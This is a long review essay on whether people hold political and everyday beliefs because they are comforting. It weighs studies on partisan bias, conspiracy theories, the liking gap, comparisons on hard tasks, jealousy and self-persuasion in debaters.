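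Bullock and colleagues think that many people answer such questions as if they were cheering for a team. Someone who enjoys criticising Reagan loses nothing by saying that inflation rose, unless a correct answer earns money. The results of paying for "don't know" suggest that many others had no belief either way and picked whatever answer suited their party. In the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna similarly found that a payment reduced partisan bias on questions about economic conditions by roughly half, as did a written request to answer accurately.

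The payments gave people no new information about inflation, so anyone who answered better must already have known or suspected the truth. This is a problem for a defender who might see the result as support for the second prediction because people became less biased when errors became more expensive. Engelmann and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had no better answer to give once a pattern had vanished, which may be why larger prizes didn't help them.

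The hypothesis is about what people believe. A man who tells a pollster that the economy is collapsing but privately thinks it's fine isn't comforting himself with a falsehood. Paying people for correct answers didn't close the whole gap, though, and what remains may be sincere. Payments could also make the gap in beliefs look smaller than it is, if some people gave the answer they expected the researchers to mark as correct while still believing something else.

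Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people still said morality was declining when they were paid to be accurate, so they weren't just saying it to support their party. Conservatives saw more decline than liberals, but liberals saw it too.

### Do conspiracy theories calm people down?

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of people who secretly plot to do harm. Belief in such theories is a good test of the comfort hypothesis because the theories are frightening, yet many psychologists think people adopt them to feel safer. In a representative survey of Australians and New Zealanders, 7% agreed that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals that government officials have ordered pilots to spray. According to a popular theory, such a belief appeals to people who feel threatened because it gives them an explanation and someone to blame.

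Fox, Williams and Hill review the evidence in *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?* Anxious people tend to believe more conspiracy theories, with an average correlation of .19 in one meta-analysis. But anxiety might lead people to the theories, the theories might make people anxious, or something else, such as poverty, might cause both.

To separate these possibilities, researchers question the same people repeatedly and compare each person's anxiety and beliefs with their own usual levels. The comfort hypothesis predicts that a woman who is more anxious than usual in March will believe in more conspiracy theories than usual in April, and then be calmer than usual in May. The first change would suggest that anxiety led her to the beliefs, and the second that the beliefs helped.

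Luisa Liekefett, Oliver Christ and Julia Becker looked for this pattern in two studies of Germans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fox and colleagues then ran a study with more surveys in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and registered 15 hypotheses beforehand. The table also includes a study by Chan and colleagues, who asked about COVID-19 theories.

| Study | Surveys | After more distress than usual, did people believe more? | After believing more than usual, did people feel worse? |
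|---|---|---|---|
| Liekefett and colleagues, 405 people | 4 over about two months | No | Yes |
| Liekefett and colleagues, 1,012 people | 4 over about a year | Only after feeling more averse to uncertainty | No |
| Chan and colleagues | 5 | No | No |
| Fox and colleagues, 970 people | 7, a month apart | Slightly, for anxiety only | No |

The results slightly support the first step of the comfort hypothesis. A rise in anxiety or in dislike of uncertainty sometimes came before a rise in belief, but the effects were small and appeared in only some of the studies. On the second step, Liekefett and colleagues found no sign that people became calmer after their belief grew, and in their shorter study people became more anxious and felt more threatened.

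These studies could have missed a brief benefit, since someone who felt relieved for an evening after finding an explanation might be back to normal by the next survey. The method also only detects what happens when beliefs change during the study, and many participants had presumably formed their views years earlier.

Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, argue that earlier researchers missed a benefit for another reason. They surveyed 441 Americans in June 2020 about two theories, that the authorities were exaggerating the danger of COVID-19 and that someone had released the virus on purpose. Belief in these theories had almost no link with stress (a standardised effect of −0.06, which could easily be chance). But people who had lost money in the pandemic were both more stressed and more likely to believe the theories. People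 who tend to see plots everywhere were also more likely to believe them, and may have been more stressed anyway. When Granados Samayoa and colleagues compared people who were alike in both respects, stronger believers reported less stress (−0.24).

They also analysed data on 712 British people and found that, after the same adjustments, those who believed similar claims were more content a few months later. The link weakened with time.

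Some of this effect might have come from the reassuring thought that the virus was harmless, rather than from belief in a plot. But Granados Samayoa and colleagues got much the same results when they analysed each claim separately, including the claim that people had created the virus deliberately. A more serious problem is that belief in the two theories correlated at .71 with the general tendency to see plots, so few people have the calming beliefs without the stressful tendency. The unadjusted figure, which describes how believers felt overall, suggests that they were about as stressed as everyone else.

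The adjusted figure still matters for the hypothesis, because a belief can relieve someone whose life is otherwise getting worse. It is probably the best evidence that a frightening political belief can console people. But these studies measured existing beliefs and didn't assign them at random, so people who were calmer to begin with may have found it easier to dismiss the danger.

### Is a sinister order better than none?

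Defenders of the comfort hypothesis have proposed several ways a gloomy or unfair picture of society might console people. According to compensatory control theory, people need to feel that the world is orderly. When they feel they have lost control of their own lives, they look for something else that is in control, such as a god, a government or even an enemy. *Motivation for aggressive religious radicalization* summarises the idea as a preference for sinister order over chaos.

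Aaron Kay and colleagues provided well-known evidence for this in 2008. They asked some people to remember an event they couldn't control and others to remember one they could. The first group then believed more strongly in a God who controls events. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen, Kay and others published a much larger replication with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, following a plan that a journal had approved in advance. Remembering a lack of control didn't increase belief in a controlling God, and they judged the evidence for no effect to be moderate to strong. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in such a God, but Dutch people who felt that way didn't.

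This failure concerns belief in God, so it doesn't directly show that people find no comfort in believing in conspiracies. But it removes much of the reason to think that briefly losing control makes people look for someone in charge. *Motivation for aggressive religious radicalization* also describes another explanation for experiments in which threats increase belief in conspiracies, which is that anxiety makes people more alert to strange and hostile possibilities. By this account, a frightened person suspects a conspiracy for the same reason he mistakes noises at night for burglars, and the suspicion makes him feel worse.

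The psychologist John Jost argues that people also find comfort in the existing social order. According to his system justification theory, first developed with Mahzarin Banaji, people want to see their society as fair and legitimate, even when it treats them badly. A low-paid cleaner might think that rich people earned their money, because it would hurt to think she was poor for no good reason.

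Jost and colleagues predicted that, under some conditions, people at the bottom would defend the system more than people at the top, because they have the most injustice to explain away. Mark Brandt tested this in 2013 with surveys of 151,794 people in the United States and many other countries. Poorer and lower-status people usually saw the system as less legitimate than others did, or about equally legitimate. Brandt also found little sign of the predicted pattern in countries with more inequality or more civil liberties.

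Brandt's results don't rule out the milder claim that it feels good to think one's society is fair. But the people who think their society is fair are mostly those it has treated well, and their own experience gives them a reason to think so.

### The pleasures of being angry and in the know

Some defenders drop the claim that these beliefs are reassuring and argue that they give other pleasures. Schaefer (2022) argues in *Buying into conspiracy theories can be exciting* that conspiracy theories let believers feel smarter than everyone else and make the world fit together like a solved puzzle. His example is QAnon, whose followers think Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal. When Trump announced that he had COVID-19 and wrote that "we will get through this TOGETHER", some followers read the capital letters as "to get her", a hint that Hillary Clinton was about to go to prison.

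In *Insight in the Conspiracist's Mind*, Van de Cruys, Bervoets and colleagues (2023) argue that people enjoy discovering things for themselves, and that the sudden feeling of insight makes a conclusion seem true and feel like their own. In experiments they cite, people who searched the internet for an answer became more overconfident about their knowledge than people who received the same information without searching. If they are right, telling people to do their own research is an effective way to persuade them of a theory, whether or not it is true. But Van de Cruys and colleagues admit that researchers still know little about how conspiracy believers search for information.

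These pleasures are probably real, but they don't show that people can't handle the truth. Nobody needs protection from the fact that aircraft trails are frozen water vapour. A believer in chemtrails might find that fact dull and enjoy the theory the way other people enjoy detective novels. That would support the by-product account more than the comfort hypothesis.

The evidence that people seek out anger is also mixed. Robertson and colleagues expected angry words to attract clicks, but found no clear effect. In a less strict exploratory analysis, words that expressed outrage seemed to attract clicks. The researchers suggest that anger may matter more when people share news publicly than when they read it alone, which would make anger a social pleasure.

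### How to keep comfort testable

Each of these replies is reasonable by itself, but they become a problem when a defender can choose among them after learning what someone believes. If a man trusts his government, the defender can say he finds comfort in a fair system. If he thinks a cabal controls it, he finds comfort in knowing who is in charge. If he thinks nobody is in charge, he enjoys being wiser than the people who haven't noticed. No opinion of the government would then count against the hypothesis, and calling a belief comforting would mean only that somebody holds it.

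To avoid this, defenders need a measure of comfort that doesn't depend on what people believe. For example, researchers could ask one group of partisans to rate, from −5 to 5, how they would feel if they learned for certain that each of forty political claims was true, and if they learned it was false. Suppose a man answers −3 for learning that crime is rising and 2 for learning that it isn't. For him, the claim that crime is rising has a comfort score of −5, the first rating minus the second. The researchers would ask a second group how likely they think each claim is. If the strong version of the hypothesis is right, the second group's mistakes should mostly favour claims that the first group scored above zero.

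Both groups would need to come from the same party, because news of a recession may please people whose opponents are in government. The researchers would also have to finalize the scores before looking at the second group's answers. A defender of the model who thinks people enjoy anger or excitement could add those feelings to the scale if she does so in advance.

People can be wrong about how they would feel, so it would help to measure their feelings directly. Lees and Cikara could have done this in their correction experiment by asking about people's moods before and after telling them that their opponents objected less than they had thought. If the grim belief had been protecting people, the correction should have made them feel worse. It seems more likely that they would have felt slightly relieved.

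### Allies and rivals

On the social account, a belief can be useful without being pleasant, so gloomy political beliefs are less puzzling. David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton applied this idea to politics in 2023 and called the result alliance theory. They argue that people's political beliefs depend less on abstract values than on which groups they see as allies. In their account, people excuse their allies' wrongdoing, exaggerate their allies' grievances, and attribute their allies' successes to merit and failures to circumstances. People do the opposite for rivals. For example, a voter might blame poverty on closed factories in a friendly town but on laziness in a hostile one.

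Alliance theory therefore predicts that people's errors will flatter their allies and blame their rivals, whether or not those errors are comforting. An exaggerated belief that the other party hates us fits this prediction well, because it makes our side the victims. So does pessimism about the economy that lasts only while the other party governs. The theory could also explain why Americans' opinions about abortion predict their opinions about climate change and the minimum wage, a pattern Williams emphasises, although these subjects have no obvious logical connection. Parties combine such positions to win elections, and nothing suggests that the same combination would comfort the same people.

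The idea that people believe what comforts them explains some political beliefs less well than others. Liberals and conservatives both tend to think that morality is declining, and people who think so blame almost everybody, including their own generation. In Lees and Cikara's experiment, participants overestimated the hostility between two unnamed parties, even though they had no side to favor. Both errors are easier to explain by what people hear and remember than by a desire for comfort.

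Williams's own theory is close to alliance theory. He argues that loyalty to a party makes people want to advocate for it, so without noticing they become something like its press secretaries, who have to find arguments for positions they didn't choose. Williams told the science magazine Nautilus that this creates a market in which media companies and people on social media profit by supplying arguments for what their audiences already want to believe. An alarming argument could sell as well as a reassuring one if it makes the other side look bad.

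He acknowledges that critics can explain much of this evidence without motivated reasoning, because supporters of different parties read different news and trust different sources. In recent research, partisans have changed even strongly held opinions when they saw good arguments against them, which is surprising if they are defending those opinions no matter what.

Partisans' reactions to a change of party policy are particularly hard to explain with the comfort hypothesis. Williams cites studies in which voters quickly revised their beliefs after their party switched sides on an issue. If people had held the old belief because it spared them fear, they should have been reluctant to give it up, since a threat is no less frightening after a party leader changes her mind about it. We would expect a quick revision from people who defend their party as a press secretary would, but also from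 people who had relied on the party for information, so the revision alone doesn't show which they were.

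## Painful beliefs in everyday life

A gloomy political belief may help a party, so it's hard to tell what the belief does for the person who holds it. Many painful everyday beliefs don't help any party, such as the suspicion that a new acquaintance found you dull, that everyone else is out having fun, or that a headache means a tumour. If the strong version of the comfort hypothesis is right, people should rarely hold such beliefs on weak evidence. The cause of these beliefs also matters, because a motive or emotion may push a person towards the painful answer, or she may just have drawn the wrong conclusion from limited information.

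### Thinking that people like us less than they do

Boothby, Cooney and colleagues (2018), in *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, had pairs of strangers talk for five minutes. Each person then rated how much they liked the other on a scale from 1 to 7, and guessed how much the other liked them. The average rating was 5.82 and the average guess was 5.17. Everyone both gave and received a rating, so the two averages would have been equal if the guesses were accurate. On average, people underestimated how much their partners liked them. Boothby and colleagues call this error the liking gap, and found it in four further groups.

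| Who talked | People | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, for five minutes, with suggested questions | 34 | 0.65 |
| Strangers, for five minutes, on any subject | 84 | 0.57 |
| Strangers, for as long as they liked | 102 | 0.38 |
| Members of the public at workshops (how interesting they were, from 1 to 5) | 100 | 0.68 |
| First-year students sharing rooms, over a year | 102 | 0.36 |

People who talked for longer liked each other more, but the liking gap didn't shrink. At the workshops it was 0.37 before partners had spoken and 0.68 afterwards, so talking made people more wrong about how much their partners liked them. Sprecher (2025), in *Liking gap(s) in getting-acquainted interactions*, also found the gap in a sample that combined several studies of strangers.

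People seem to show visible signs of liking each other. Two research assistants watched videos of 15 of the first conversations, and their ratings predicted how much the participants liked each other. The same ratings didn't clearly predict how much participants felt liked, though with so few conversations that could be chance. In the next study, people thought the moments that shaped their partner's impression of them were more negative than the moments that shaped their own impression of their partner. This difference accounted for about a quarter of the gap.

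Boothby and colleagues suggest that a speaker compares her story with the better version she told last week, while her listener has nothing to compare it with. They also suggest that she feels nervous and overestimates how much her nervousness shows. They call conversations "conspiracies of politeness", in which people hide what they think. Taylor and Brown thought this politeness preserves flattering illusions, because nobody hears criticism. It may also undermine those illusions, since someone who knows that people are polite has reason to discount a friendly smile.

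People might only be pretending to be modest. Boothby and colleagues offered half of the students who shared rooms a chance to win $100 for accurate answers, and the offer made no difference. But they made it only in the last survey, when the gap had already disappeared, so the result is weak evidence about whether the earlier answers were sincere.

Margaret Clark, one of the researchers, gave an explanation that favours the comfort hypothesis. According to Medical Xpress (2018), she thinks people are "self-protectively pessimistic" because they don't want to assume someone likes them before they know. This is a form of bracing for bad news. Researchers could test it by telling some pairs that they will see each other's ratings in a minute and others that they never will. If people are bracing themselves, the pairs who are about to find out should be more pessimistic.

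### Other people's social lives

People also tend to think that others have more fun. In *Home alone* (2017), Deri, Davidai and Gilovich report 11 studies with 3,293 people, including students, mall shoppers and an online panel with a range of incomes. Most thought that other people had richer and more active social lives than they did, especially when asked about things like how many parties they went to.

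People who think they go to fewer parties than average might not always be wrong, because a few people who go to a great many parties can raise the average, just as one driver with many accidents can raise the average number of accidents. But Deri and colleagues found that the pessimism disappeared when they made very sociable people come to mind less easily. They think people compare themselves with the socialites they remember first and forget the many people who stayed in.

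Ashley Whillans and colleagues found something similar among 1,099 first-year students in Vancouver. According to the Harvard Gazette, 48% thought other first-years had more close friends than they did, while 31% thought they themselves had more. Frances Chen, who worked on the study, told the UBC Department of Psychology that students see each other eating and studying together in cafés but don't see each other doing these things alone. Students can therefore wrongly conclude that others have more friends without wanting to feel left out.

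Believing that everyone else has more friends also hurts. Whillans told Quartz that students who believe this have lower wellbeing even if they are doing quite well socially. Her team's study was observational, so unhappy students may have been quicker to think they were missing out. But in experiments, Arnold, Kappes and colleagues (2021, *The Role of Comparisons in Judgments of Loneliness*) found that people felt lonelier after comparisons that made their own contact with others look worse, and less lonely after comparisons that made it look better.

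So people could feel better by thinking of a friend who never goes out, but they often don't think of one. Whillans suggested that students who believe their peers have one or two more friends than they do may sometimes benefit, because they may try harder to make friends. She thinks they give up if the difference looks too big. The students who try harder resemble Bénabou and Tirole's student who underrates herself in order to work harder, but they benefit from the discomfort of the belief.

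### Why hard tasks make people feel worse than others

Most people think they drive better than average, but this better-than-average effect reverses when a task is hard. In 1999, Justin Kruger asked students to compare themselves with their classmates on eight abilities. Accurate estimates would average about the 50th percentile, the middle of the class. The students' estimates averaged the 65th percentile for driving and the 64th for riding a bicycle, but the 28th for chess, the 27th for juggling and the 25th for programming.

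Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with 756 Americans and found the same pattern. They also varied the difficulty of each ability, for example by asking about juggling two balls or four. People rated themselves higher relative to others on the easy versions and lower on the hard ones.

Kruger thought that people judge their own skill first and don't allow enough for everyone else's. Someone who can't juggle may rate themselves below average, forgetting that hardly anybody can juggle. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that people could make the same errors even if they reasoned perfectly, because they know something about how they did and much less about how others did.

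Suppose a student expects everyone in her class to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz. After taking it, she has a rough estimate of her own score. She shouldn't trust it completely, because she may have been lucky or missed a trick question, so her best guess lies between 5 and that estimate. Her estimate is also evidence about the others' scores, because an easy quiz is easy for everyone. But it is weaker evidence about them than about her, because she may be unusually good or bad at the subject, so her guess about their scores should stay closer to 5.

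To put numbers on this, suppose that the difficulty of quizzes has a variance (a measure of spread) of 2, that differences between students have a variance of 1, and that the error in her feeling has a variance of 1. The total is 4. Difficulty and her own ability both affect her score, so she should move 3/4 of the way from 5 to her feeling when she guesses her own score. Only the difficulty affects the other students, so she should move 2/4 of the way when she guesses theirs. If her feeling happens to be exactly right, she will guess as follows:

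| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| What everyone really scores | 9 | 1 |
| Her guess about her own score | 5 + 3/4 × 4 = 8 | 5 − 3/4 × 4 = 2 |
| Her guess about the average score | 5 + 2/4 × 4 = 7 | 5 − 2/4 × 4 = 3 |
| How she thinks she compares | 1 point better | 1 point worse |

Every student can reason this way, so they will all think they are above average after the easy quiz and below average after the hard one, even if none of them wishes for either result.

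After the hard quiz, she also thinks she scored 2 when she scored 1. A researcher who asked only about her score would think she flatters herself, while one who asked only how she compared with others would think she is too modest. So we should be careful about treating either answer alone as a sign of what she wants to believe.

The results of an experiment by Moore and Healy closely fit this reasoning. Grieco and Hogarth tested the theory in four experiments. It predicted people's guesses about their own scores but did less well with comparisons, where they found no overconfidence and sometimes extreme underconfidence. The theory also doesn't easily explain why tournament chess players stay overconfident after years of public ratings.

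Other evidence that Moore and Healy review is harder to reconcile with wishful thinking. People think that common events, even bad ones, are more likely to happen to them than to others, and that rare events, even good ones, are less likely to. In one study, students thought on average that they had a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon, when the average should be about 50%. Buyers and sellers negotiating under a deadline both expect it to hurt them and help the other side.

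Most of these errors aren't very painful, because few people care much about how well they juggle. But they show how a gloomy belief can arise without any motive, and the same reasoning may apply to things people care about more, such as coping with a hard job or a new baby.

### The jealous husband

Some painful beliefs do seem to be motivated. In what philosophers call "twisted" self-deception, someone's desires or emotions lead him to believe something that he doesn't want to be true and that the evidence doesn't support. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* discusses, is a jealous husband who decides on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair.

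The philosopher Alfred Mele explains this by how bad each possible mistake seems to the husband, who can wrongly trust his wife or wrongly suspect her. If he dreads being made a fool of, he will think wrongly trusting her is worse. He will then need very little evidence to believe in the affair and a lot to believe she is faithful.

If wrongly trusting his wife seems four times as bad to a husband as wrongly suspecting her, he will lean towards suspicion once he thinks the chance of an affair is above 1 in 5. If he mostly fears ruining a good marriage, and wrongly suspecting her seems four times as bad, the chance has to be above 4 in 5. Two husbands with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions, though both hope their wives are faithful.

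Mele's account resembles the error-management account, but it depends on the consequences of error that the husband cares about, not the ones that affected his ancestors. It also covers pleasant beliefs. In another example, Josh loves a chocolate that exploited farmers may have produced. Giving it up would be a great loss to him, so he needs a lot of evidence before he believes that farmers were exploited. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would want the chocolate to be free of exploitation just as much, but he could lose his credibility if he were wrong, so he would take the evidence more seriously.

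This is an advantage over the comfort hypothesis, which explains Josh but not the husband. But the account needs an independent way to find out which mistake a person fears more. Otherwise we could infer the husband's dread of being a fool from his suspicion of his wife, and then use the dread to explain the suspicion. As with the error-management account, caution also doesn't require a false belief. The husband could ask his wife where she was on Tuesday while still thinking she is probably faithful.

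Other philosophers have tried to explain painful beliefs by the comfort they can lead to. David Pears thought that the husband's belief keeps him watchful, which helps him drive off rivals and keep his wife. Annette Barnes considered someone who is anxious about fire and comes to believe that she has left the stove on, so she goes back to the kitchen, sees that it is off, and relaxes. This explanation works well for a stove, which takes a minute to check, but the husband can't check his wife's fidelity in the same way, and each innocent explanation may give him something new to doubt.

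### Fearing illness

Health anxiety, in which people keep fearing that they are seriously ill without good medical evidence, is a similar problem. Suppose a woman with a headache thinks that missing a tumour would be a thousand times as bad as worrying about nothing. On Mele's account, she will lean towards believing she has a tumour if the chance is above about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 500, her fear makes some sense to her, and she sees a doctor. If a clear scan then lowers the chance to 1 in 20,000, she should stop believing she has a tumour.

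Some people stay frightened after a clear scan, and the harm a mistake could do doesn't explain this very well unless they think it would be enormous. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti and others argue that emotion also affects how evidence looks to people in the first place. On this view, their fear would make the scan seem less reliable and each new twinge more significant. Anxiety would cause the belief that they are ill, and the belief would make them more anxious, which is nearly the reverse of what the comfort hypothesis describes.

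By contrast, people at risk of Huntington's disease often underestimated their chance of having the gene, even when they had clear symptoms. Mele's account may explain the difference, because missing a danger is worse when something can be done about it. Someone who ignores a treatable tumour may die of it, while someone who ignores an incurable disease loses mainly the chance to plan. If this is right, we would expect people to be too alarmed about treatable diseases and too hopeful about untreatable ones. A person who lies awake convinced that she has an incurable illness would not fit this prediction.

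But much of the exaggerated fear of illness may be an ordinary mistake. Moore and Healy note that people overestimate low risks, including their risk of getting cancer and of dying in the coming year. If someone's real chance of dying this year is 1 in 1,000, she can guess far too high but only slightly too low. Uncertainty alone will therefore make people's average guess an overestimate.

### Teaching children that the world is dangerous

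Parents sometimes choose a frightening belief for their children. The psychologists Jeremy Clifton and Peter Meindl reported in 2021 that parents mistakenly think it is probably best to teach their children that the world is a bad place.

Clifton and colleagues had earlier searched novels, films, speeches, sacred texts and about 80,000 tweets for statements about what the world is like, and used them to develop a questionnaire covering 26 beliefs. One is whether the world is safe or dangerous. People who see it as dangerous expect more threats, from germs to betrayal, stay on alert and tend to think that relaxed people are irresponsible. People who see it as safe think that most things are fine until proven otherwise, and they tend to have greater wellbeing and better mental health.

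This doesn't prove that the belief makes people unhappy. Someone who grew up among violent people has good reason to think the world is dangerous, and may be unhappy because of the violence. The belief is also too vague to call false, since "the world" includes both quiet villages and war zones. But these beliefs seem to depend on more than current events, because they hardly changed during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

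The parents' mistake doesn't need an emotional explanation. Dunning's point about missing feedback applies, since a mother who warns her son about strangers won't find out which of the strangers he avoided were friendly. She may also think, as Mele's husband does, that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The belief doesn't make her more comfortable in either case, although she might feel calmer knowing she had warned him.

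### Are these people exceptions?

Someone who accepts all this could still defend the hypothesis by arguing that minds have a system that protects people from painful truths but sometimes fails, just as the immune system protects people from disease but sometimes causes allergies.

The model doesn't easily explain why people are pessimistic in situations where a protective system should work most easily. Kunda's and Dunning's work suggests that wishes influence beliefs most when the evidence is vague, as it is when you try to judge whether a stranger liked you. Very little depends on the answer, and the truth is pleasant, so a protective system would only have to let people believe it. Yet people in Boothby's studies underestimated how much strangers liked them, and so made themselves feel worse.

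These errors also follow a common pattern, which makes them look less like breakdowns in a protective system. People are gloomier when the task is harder, and their gloom goes away when they stop comparing themselves with socialites. We would expect this pattern if people were misjudging limited information in the same way, but a protective system would have to happen to fail in just these cases to produce it.

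One could also say that the hypothesis applies only to healthy people, and that shy, jealous and anxious people have lost the illusions that protect everyone else. Taylor and Brown said something similar about people with depression.

Research on the liking gap doesn't support this. Young (2025), in *Insecurity leads us to underestimate how much others like us*, describes a study by Hasagani Tissera and colleagues of 2,753 people who chatted with strangers. The vast majority underestimated how much their partners liked them. People with lower self-esteem, more social anxiety or more loneliness didn't underestimate it more than others did.

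This is compatible with the larger gap that Boothby and colleagues found among shy people, because they compared how much each shy person liked her partner with how much she felt liked in return, and both are her own opinions. Tissera and colleagues also found that this gap was larger in insecure people. The link with insecurity disappeared when they compared how much a person felt liked with how much her partner really liked her.

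*Evaluating the Psychological and Social Nature of Actual and Perceived Liking Gaps*, by Tissera and colleagues, has a supplement with results for students who talked to a second partner. Students who felt more liked had higher self-esteem (a coefficient of 0.36), but students whose partners actually liked them more did not (0.04). Humberg and colleagues found something similar for intelligence. Thinking well of oneself goes with wellbeing whether or not the opinion is accurate, and most people, including healthy ones, underestimate how well they come across.

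*Do We Worry too Much About What Others Think of Us?* (2024) reports that the gap first appears at about age five and grows with age, probably because children begin to understand that their actions affect what others think. It would be odd to call such an ordinary part of growing up an illness.

Restricting the hypothesis to healthy people also requires a definition of health that doesn't include a cheerful view of oneself. Otherwise, healthy people would have comforting beliefs by definition. Taylor and Brown avoided the equivalent problem by leaving accuracy out of their definition, and anyone who restricts the hypothesis this way would have to leave out optimism too.

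The restriction would also exclude people who are depressed or constantly afraid, who should most need protection from the truth. But Aaron Beck, who helped develop cognitive behavioural therapy in the 1960s, thought that people stay depressed because they hold inaccurate, gloomy beliefs about themselves, the world and the future. Therapists using his approach help patients check those beliefs against the evidence, and the treatment can work as well as medication even in severe depression. Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from changing the beliefs, but many patients seem to do better after examining the evidence more closely.

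In a related theory from around 1990, Ronnie Janoff-Bulman proposed that most healthy people assume the world is benevolent until a trauma shatters the assumption. If they depended on that belief, we would expect terrible events to change their view of the world greatly. Some later studies found only small effects, even among people with highly traumatic experiences.

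## Does bias change with the audience?

Many pleasant beliefs fit the comfort hypothesis and the social account equally well, but changing the audience is one way to tell the two apart. If a man overrates his driving to protect himself from the truth, he should do so just as much when nobody will ever ask about it. Under the social account, he should rate himself more highly when he is about to defend his opinion to other people.

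Williams, who compared partisans to press secretaries, would expect the audience to matter. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, he says that people tend to reason well when they want the truth, and that much of their worst reasoning happens when they want to persuade others or protect their reputation.

The useful experiments on whether bias changes with the audience ask people in private what they believe and pay them for being right, because people may just be boasting when they talk to an audience.

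### Paid to impress an interviewer

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich ten minutes to solve puzzles from an intelligence test, and compared each person's score with those of three anonymous others. They then told half of the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", who were other participants, that they had done well. The other half were not told. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and honest answers gave them the best chance of winning €3.

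Half of all participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%, and the others 57.8%. This difference was statistically significant only with the inclusion of one person in the second group who put their chance at 5%. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people, the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%, so the effect is probably real.

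A defender of the comfort hypothesis could say that people became optimistic in order to enjoy the prospect of €15. In the larger experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for this motive and for a wish to feel less guilty about lying. They found no evidence of either, but they did find tentative evidence that people wanted to be more persuasive.

The experiment also tested whether confidence persuades. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that hinted at whether they were in the top two. The hint was right three times out of four, so some people became more or less confident through luck alone. Each contestant then told four employers, one at a time, a single sentence giving their chance of being in the top two. Among people with the same real result, employers rated those who had seen an encouraging ball about 6 points higher out of 100. About half of this benefit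 came from the number they claimed, and the rest from something else, perhaps their manner.

An extra point of confidence raised an employer's rating by about 0.32 points, so the 4 to 6 points of confidence that people gained from expecting an interview would have raised their ratings by only 1 or 2 points. In some sessions, employers first read a short guide to spotting liars, and confidence then didn't seem to help at all. But few contestants in those sessions saw a misleading ball, so this result is hard to interpret.

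### Choosing what to find out

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, found a similar effect without any face-to-face meeting. They gave 600 Americans a quiz of 30 general knowledge questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince strangers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own results for a reward. The other half estimated their results first, without knowing that they would have to persuade anyone. People who wrote the essay first thought they had beaten 72.9% of the others, compared with 69.8% for people who estimated first, though the two groups had scored about the same.

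Some participants could choose ten of their answers to check before they began. Those about to write the essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their score. The essay writers had chosen a fairly typical set of their answers, so this gap doesn't show that they were looking for flattering news. The others had checked answers they were unsure of, which is sensible for someone who wants an accurate estimate. In a smaller laboratory study with 100 students, however, those about to persuade did pick answers that made them look about 12 points better than they were.

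In an earlier experiment, people persuaded themselves of something unrelated to their own abilities. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid people to write a persuasive speech. According to Scientific American, the 306 participants described a fictional man named Mark after watching short videos of him, and could stop watching whenever they liked. In some versions, Mark first recycled and returned a wallet, and later punched a friend. In others, the order was reversed.

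People who had to write an essay making Mark, a fictional man, sound likeable stopped watching videos about him sooner if the good ones came first. They then liked him more themselves, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People who had to make him sound bad showed the opposite pattern. The comfort hypothesis doesn't obviously explain this result, because people don't need protection from the truth about a fictional man. But they might have stopped early because they had enough material for the essay, rather than to deceive themselves.

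### Debaters who came to agree with themselves

Debating competitions are a good place to study persuasion because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning their side, and answered questions just before they spoke.

The debaters estimated how likely a relevant fact was to be true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area brought Britain more disadvantages than advantages. They also estimated how likely teams arguing for the motion were to win most of the debates in other rooms, which didn't depend on the debater's own skill. Both questions offered prizes for accuracy. Finally,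 the debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Debaters on opposite sides held the same average beliefs about the facts at the start of the tournament. After preparing, those arguing for a motion rated facts supporting it as 7.2 points more likely to be true than those arguing against it did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Their donations barely differed. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't clearly change any of this, and the next day the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size just after the debates.

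Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50. The larger prize didn't reduce the bias about facts. It may have reduced the bias about winning, but that difference could be due to chance. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as less experienced ones, but just as much about winning.

The table compares these results with the two experiments in which people argued for their own ability.

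| What people had to argue | People | Change in private belief | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had done well on an intelligence test | 688 | About 6 points out of 100 | 0.31 |
| They had done well on a quiz | 600 | 0.65 of a question out of 31 | 0.11 |
| A side in a debate (facts) | 473 | 7 points out of 100 | 0.26 |
| A side in a debate (who will win) | 473 | 6 points out of 100 | 0.23 |

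Older laboratory studies, many of them on bargaining and mock trials, found much larger effects. But Schwardmann and colleagues knew of only one that had been exactly replicated, and the effect was about half as large in the replication. They suspect that journals preferred to publish large results.

*Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the debating data, and the main results held up in every check. However, compared with their beliefs at the start, debaters arguing for a motion moved 9.3 points towards it, while those arguing against it hardly moved away. Schwardmann and colleagues had instead compared the debaters with judges who took no side, and concluded that the two sides had moved about equally. Both findings could be right if thinking about a motion makes the facts in its favour seem more likely to everyone.

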